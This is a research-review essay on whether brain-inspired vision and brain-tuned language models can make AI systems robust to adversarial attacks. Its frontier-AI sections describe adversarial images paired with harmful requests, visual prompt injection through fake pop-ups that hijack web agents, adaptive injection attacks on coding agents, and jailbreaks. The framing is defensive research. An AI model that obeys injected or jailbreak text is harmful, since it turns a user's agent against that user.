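Neural co-training requires brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much good recordings could help. An adversarially trained CNN, the teacher, stood in for the brain because it was robust and could supply unlimited data. A student network was trained either on the teacher's labels alone or on both the labels and how similarly the teacher's three convolutional layers represented different pictures. In both cases, the student was trained only on clean examples.

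The data came from MNIST-1D, a generated dataset of simple one-dimensional signals. With the smallest training set and a perturbation budget of 0.16, the results were:

| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Training the student to match the teacher's activity gave about three quarters of the robustness gain from adversarial training, without showing the student any attacks. This is the clearest evidence that a student can learn robustness to attacks from a teacher's responses to clean examples. Experiments with Safarani's simulated teacher had shown this only for corruptions.

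The student had ideal conditions, though, because its teacher was another CNN and the recordings covered whole layers without noise. When the team moved to CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy and cover a small fraction of the neurons, so this result matters more for co-training than the 62%. It also supports cleaning up the recordings with a predictive model first, as the mouse study did.

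Combining activity matching with adversarial training added at most one point over adversarial training alone. Mineault's group estimates that doubling the training compute would add about as much. For a small network, doubling the compute is far cheaper than months of recording from monkeys. For a very large one, it could cost more than the recordings, but the simulations don't show that activity matching would still add a point at that size. The simulations might also understate the benefit of brain data, because a brain could be a better model to match than the adversarially trained CNN that stood in for it.

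### Adding biology to adversarial training

Attempts to combine brain-inspired defenses with adversarial training on real networks have had mixed results. In the CNN-F experiments, feedback raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 6.6 points, and a sparse-coding front end also helped in the LCANets study. Fixed correlations between units lowered accuracy on two of three datasets when attacks used the same perturbation size as in training. Learned noise seemed to help until attackers averaged their gradients over the noise, and the accuracy of k-winners-take-all networks fell from 50% to almost zero under an adaptive attack.

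One likely reason for the failures is that the added mechanism weakened the attacks used in training. MeanSparse avoids this by coming last. Its designers freeze a finished, adversarially trained network, measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, and apply

output = μ if |input − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise output = input

before every activation function. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2. Small pushes inside that band have no effect. A larger α blocks more of the attacker's changes but also discards useful information. On one ImageNet network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 52.2% to 53.9%, while α = 0.5 lowered it to 43.1% and cost almost 12 points of clean accuracy.

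MeanSparse resembles the thresholds in the competition-based defenses, though it isn't a brain model. It shares their weakness of having zero gradient inside the band. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that an adaptive attack lowers accuracy slightly but leaves it well above the original network's. They also found gains under black-box attacks. The improvement is probably real, but the earlier scores of 73.7% and 59.6% are a more cautious benchmark. MeanSparse gave no comparable benefit to networks without adversarial training.

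HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a list of published results, reports a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 82.6%, for a winner-takes-all network with PGD training. The same network scores 92.3% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack would beat the RobustBench record by seven points, but RobustBench wouldn't admit it because its units compete at random. AutoAttack can also badly overestimate the robustness of networks with this kind of randomness, as it did for the V1 model in the wavelet study, so the 82.6% needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

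A useful experiment would test two versions of a network, one with a brain-inspired component added before adversarial training and one with it added afterward, and compare each with a plain network given the same total compute. If the component helps only when added afterward, then in the other version it probably interfered with the attack used during training.

### Does breadth matter more than peak strength?

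Supporters of brain-inspired defenses object that these comparisons reward a network for resisting one kind of change at one size. People cope with fog, blur and noise as well as tiny perturbations, and a defense that helps a little with everything may be more useful than one that helps a lot with L∞ attacks. Shah and Raj make this case for R-Blur, and their own averages test it:

| ImageNet result | Adversarial training | R-Blur |
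|---|---|---|
| Mild attacks and corruptions | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Severe attacks and corruptions | 30.6% | 18.2% |

R-Blur scored 4.8 points higher than adversarial training on corrupted images but 26.3 points lower on attacked ones. On a mix of the two, it would do better overall only if attacks made up less than about 15% of the images. On Ecoset, a set of photographs of everyday objects, that threshold is 23%.

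Engineers who worry mainly about fog and sensor noise can train on altered images, so that method is a better comparison for brain-inspired defenses than adversarial training. In the original VOneNet experiments, a network trained on altered images beat the VOneNet on corruptions by more than 12 points.

Averaging scores over kinds of damage makes sense for accidental damage such as weather, but an attacker will use whichever change works best. If the attacker can choose between corruptions and white-box attacks, the relevant score is the lower of the two, which is 34.2% for adversarial training and 17.2% for R-Blur. The attacker could also choose a norm that the designers never trained on, and there the argument for defenses that cover many kinds of damage is stronger. On MNIST, analysis by synthesis resisted L2 attacks far better than an L∞-trained network did. None of the brain-inspired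 defenses has shown that kind of advantage on ImageNet at standard budgets.

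## Can brain-inspired defenses protect frontier AI systems?

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, face a wider range of attacks than image classifiers because they answer questions about pictures, read web pages and, as agents, click buttons and send messages for their users. Brain-inspired vision could help defend them against pictures with small adversarial changes, but the evidence so far comes from much smaller networks. This approach is much less useful against written instructions that trick a model into misbehaving.

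### Altered images

A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting layer translates them into a form the language model can use. An attacker who alters the picture can influence everything the model writes about it.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested such attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model far smaller than a frontier system. They replaced its standard encoder, CLIP, with adversarially trained ones and attacked each version at 8/255 with full access to the weights. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures.

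| Vision encoder | Clean | Auto-PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training on captioned web images | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the other parts | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

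In the last row, the team also trained the connecting layer and the language model on attacked images, which added about four points under the stronger attack. The same training with the standard encoder lowered clean accuracy to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero. This training apparently helps only if the encoder is already robust, and the encoder is the part that brain-inspired designs try to improve.

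The encoder in the ImageNet row did worse than the fine-tuned CLIP even on clean pictures, probably because it had never learned to connect pictures with language. It is also a smaller network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But most brain-inspired networks have also been trained only on ImageNet or smaller datasets, so they may have the same problem.

Malik's team also tried adding random noise to each picture, which is similar to neural noise. This raised the standard model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over the noise. However, the team reports that the noise doesn't protect the model against a fully white-box adaptive attacker.

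Robust encoders also reduced toxic output when attackers paired altered pictures with harmful requests, although the encoders hadn't been trained on such attacks. More robust vision can therefore protect a language model from some attempts to override its safety training.

### Hidden instructions and adversarial prompts

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested this with deceptive pop-ups on web pages. Averaged across defenses, their adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time both against agents that see only screenshots (10 defenses) and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links (11 defenses). The agents ran on small open models, so the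 figure doesn't apply to frontier systems.

The researchers also trained a detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every unmodified attack, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other.

Frontier models do much better, though the result depends on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that on a fixed collection of injection attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer. But an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 31 of them. Probes, which inspect incoming content before the model acts on it, lowered that to 18. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so many attempts or so much information about their target.

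The earlier Claude Opus 5 shows a similar contrast. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its browser agents in 129 scenarios, yet the adaptive coding attacker succeeded in 27 of 40 without probes and 11 of 40 with them. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as their attackers. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

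Users can also attack a model with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. OpenAI says that it used new safety-training techniques for GPT-6 Astra and that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Brain-inspired defenses would have to improve on models that already have this kind of protection.

### The case for digital twins

Mineault and colleagues make the most detailed case that neuroscience could help. They propose building *digital twins* of sensory areas, networks that predict how an animal's neurons would respond to any picture or sound. Researchers could run experiments on a twin that are impossible in an animal, work out what makes its features robust, and build the same property into AI systems. They could also use the twin directly as a vision network, or its predictions as cleaner targets for neural co-training.

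A twin has two parts. A shared *core* turns each picture into features, and every neuron has its own *readout*, a weighted sum of those features. To estimate how much recording a twin needs, Mineault's group gathered results from ten studies and fitted the curve

share explained = S(a · log t + c)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), t is the recording time, and a and c are constants for each brain area. The share explained is how much of a neuron's predictable variation the twin captures. By this estimate, it reaches 80% after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. One session with current electrodes lasts three to four hours at most, so macaque V1 is just within reach, while V4 would probably require recordings over several days.

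These are the times needed to model individual neurons, and the core needs far more data. In one set of mouse recordings, the fitted slope a was 1.13 for the readouts but only 0.15 for the core. With natural logarithms, doubling the ratio of explained to unexplained variation would take about 1.8 times as much data for the readouts and about 100 times as much for the core. If a poor core's features can account for at most 70% of a neuron's predictable variation, no amount of recording will raise that neuron's score above 70%.

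Researchers can train one core on data from many animals, so they need less data from each new one. A core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. Recording technology is also improving. Mineault's group estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging.

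Even an accurate twin might not be robust. Most of the recording-time estimates come from twins tested on pictures like those in their training data. In McNeal and Ratan Murty's experiments, models that predicted human fMRI responses well gave very different predictions after tiny changes to a picture. Mineault's group therefore wants to record how neurons respond to adversarial images and train twins on those responses as well. Chong Guo's team has made such recordings, but only at 21 sites in one monkey.

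Mineault and colleagues are cautious about their own proposal. They describe the direct path from neural data to robust networks as rather narrow, because adding a robust teacher's activity to adversarial training gained at most one point in their simulations. They are more hopeful that understanding how the brain forms robust features will inspire new algorithms. As of 2024, they knew of no one who had simply trained a network to imitate neural data at scale and tested its robustness.

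Co-training has since made some progress. For example, Shao's fMRI-matched networks kept their advantage at a perturbation size of 4/255, though only on a 50-class task.

### Why skeptics doubt that this will scale

Skeptics can point to a large gap between these results and the robustness a frontier model needs. The simulated retina and V1 kept only 3% accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of 4/255, and co-training on monkey IT showed gains at a quarter to half of a brightness step. The adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA were tested against perturbations of 8/255. Some brain-inspired mechanisms, including k-winners-take-all and the multi-resolution ensemble, seemed to work at that size, but adaptive attacks removed most of their robustness. There seems to be no published case of a brain-inspired defense withstanding adaptive attacks in a large multimodal model.

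White-box tests may be too strict for frontier models whose developers keep the weights secret. An outsider often has to build an altered picture using another model and hope that it also fools the target. Shao's brain-matched networks resisted these transferred pictures better than equally smooth networks did. This advantage could matter in practice, but it might shrink if attackers built their pictures using a similar brain-matched network, and it wouldn't protect a model whose weights had leaked.

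Brain-inspired defenses are harder to apply to text than to images. A pixel value can change by an amount too small to see, and blur or noise can hide the change, but words have no equally small steps. Some jailbreaks use strings of characters that look meaningless to people, and a more humanlike model of language might help with those. But many prompt injections are readable. The pop-ups that Zhang and Zhong's group used looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices and involved no pixel-level changes, so a model with perfect human vision would have read the same words.

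George Chalhoub of University College London explains in Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". To resist it, an agent has to track who wrote a sentence and whether that person is allowed to give it instructions. The visual cortex doesn't solve that problem, and the success of phishing shows that people don't solve it reliably. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that mental shortcuts leave people open to manipulation and recommend copying only selected properties of the brain.

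### Foveated vision-language models

Developers already use one brain-inspired idea, foveation, in multimodal models, but mostly to save computation. Pramod and Deza trace this motive to the 1990s, when engineers used foveation to run vision systems on robots with very little computing power. Today's models divide a picture into tokens, the units a language model processes, and a high-resolution picture takes many of them.

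*Foveated Reasoning* (Min, Valkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that starts with a low-resolution view and fetches sharp detail from selected regions as it reasons. The model learned first from worked examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate answers and discouraged fetching everything. The method improved accuracy when the number of visual tokens was tightly limited.

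*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses foveation to study human eye movements. Its model scores each region of a picture and converts the scores into probabilities that the region will be fixated next. As the model learns to choose fixations that help it understand the scene, its fixations come to resemble people's.

No one seems to have tested the robustness of such models. A low-resolution first view should remove some of the fine patterns that attackers use, but zooming in brings them back. An attacker could also try to steer the model toward a harmful region or away from an important one. Foveation is unlikely to help against attacks that use on-screen text, because an agent has to see text sharply to read it. A fair test would attack the choice of regions and the final answer together, and compare the model with an ordinary one that uses the same number of tokens.

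### Language models tuned on brain data

*Brain-tuning* is the closest thing to neural co-training for language. Researchers further train a finished model to predict the brain activity of people who heard or read the same words. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), they average a speech model's outputs over a stretch of audio, add a layer that predicts the fMRI response, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

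Brain-tuned models get better at predicting brain activity. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports an average improvement of 12.5%, but it also reports an 11.1% improvement from tuning on features from LLaMA, an ordinary language model, so most of the gain didn't require brain data. According to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), the benefit of brain-tuning extends to recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) also finds that tuned models do better on tasks that depend on meaning.

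Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether similarity to the brain matters for language skills. They used three fairly small models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and fMRI scans of people reading stories. Their training loss had the same form as in neural co-training:

L = 0.1 · L_language + 10 · L_brain

One version reversed the gradient from the brain term, so the model lost information about brain activity but kept its ability to predict words. A control version used the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order.

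On more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost brain information did worse overall than the controls, especially on grammar and meaning. The results for GPT-2 were less clear. A third version, tuned toward the brain data, did better than both. The shuffled control makes this fairly good evidence that some features that predict brain activity also help with language.

Results on these datasets aren't evidence of robustness, because the datasets measure linguistic skill, and a model that understands a hidden instruction better might follow it more accurately. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models will be safer, but there seem to be no published tests of brain-tuned models against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

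### Experiments that could change minds

The most useful experiment would compare three encoders inside the same multimodal model: one adversarially trained, one brain-inspired, and one that combines both approaches. The brain-inspired encoder could have a V1 front end or learn from brain recordings. All three versions should train on the same captioned images and use the same total compute, including the compute used to answer questions.

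Malik and colleagues offer a cheap first step. They trained one linear layer, W, to translate a robust encoder's features φ(x) into CLIP's features by minimizing

1 − cos( φ_CLIP(x), Wφ(x) )

They then attacked the translated features with ten-step PGD at 1/255 and measured how well the features still matched the object names. The encoders that did best in this test also did better in LLaVA than the one trained only on ImageNet. If a brain-inspired encoder fails this test, training a full multimodal model around it probably isn't worthwhile.

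The target for encoders that pass is the performance of Malik's adversarially trained encoder. It kept about 26% accuracy under the stronger attack at 8/255, or 30% with further training, and scored about 50% on clean pictures. Testers would also have to adapt the attack to the new encoder. Small gains would be hard to detect. With the 2,000 questions that Malik's team used, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about one point. For a one-point gain to be twice its standard error, testers would need about 17,000 questions per version, or somewhat fewer if they compared the versions' answers question by question.

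Skeptics would have good reason to reconsider if a brain-inspired encoder came close to 26% without adversarial training, or if brain data added several points to an adversarially trained encoder and a synthetic target with matching statistics didn't. Optimists would have good reason to give up on the direct path if accuracy fell to near zero under an adaptive attack, or if the synthetic target worked as well as brain data. Neither result would rule out the indirect path, in which researchers learn a principle from a digital twin and build it into a network without using brain data.

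In a similar experiment for language, researchers would tune one model on real brain recordings and another on shuffled ones, then give both the same safety training. They would have an adaptive attacker try to hijack each model, and check that both still completed ordinary tasks equally well. Anthropic's probes, which need no brain data, reduced the number of coding scenarios in which an attacker succeeded from 31 to 18 out of 40. To justify the cost of the scans, brain tuning would need to produce a reduction of about that size or add to the effect of the probes.
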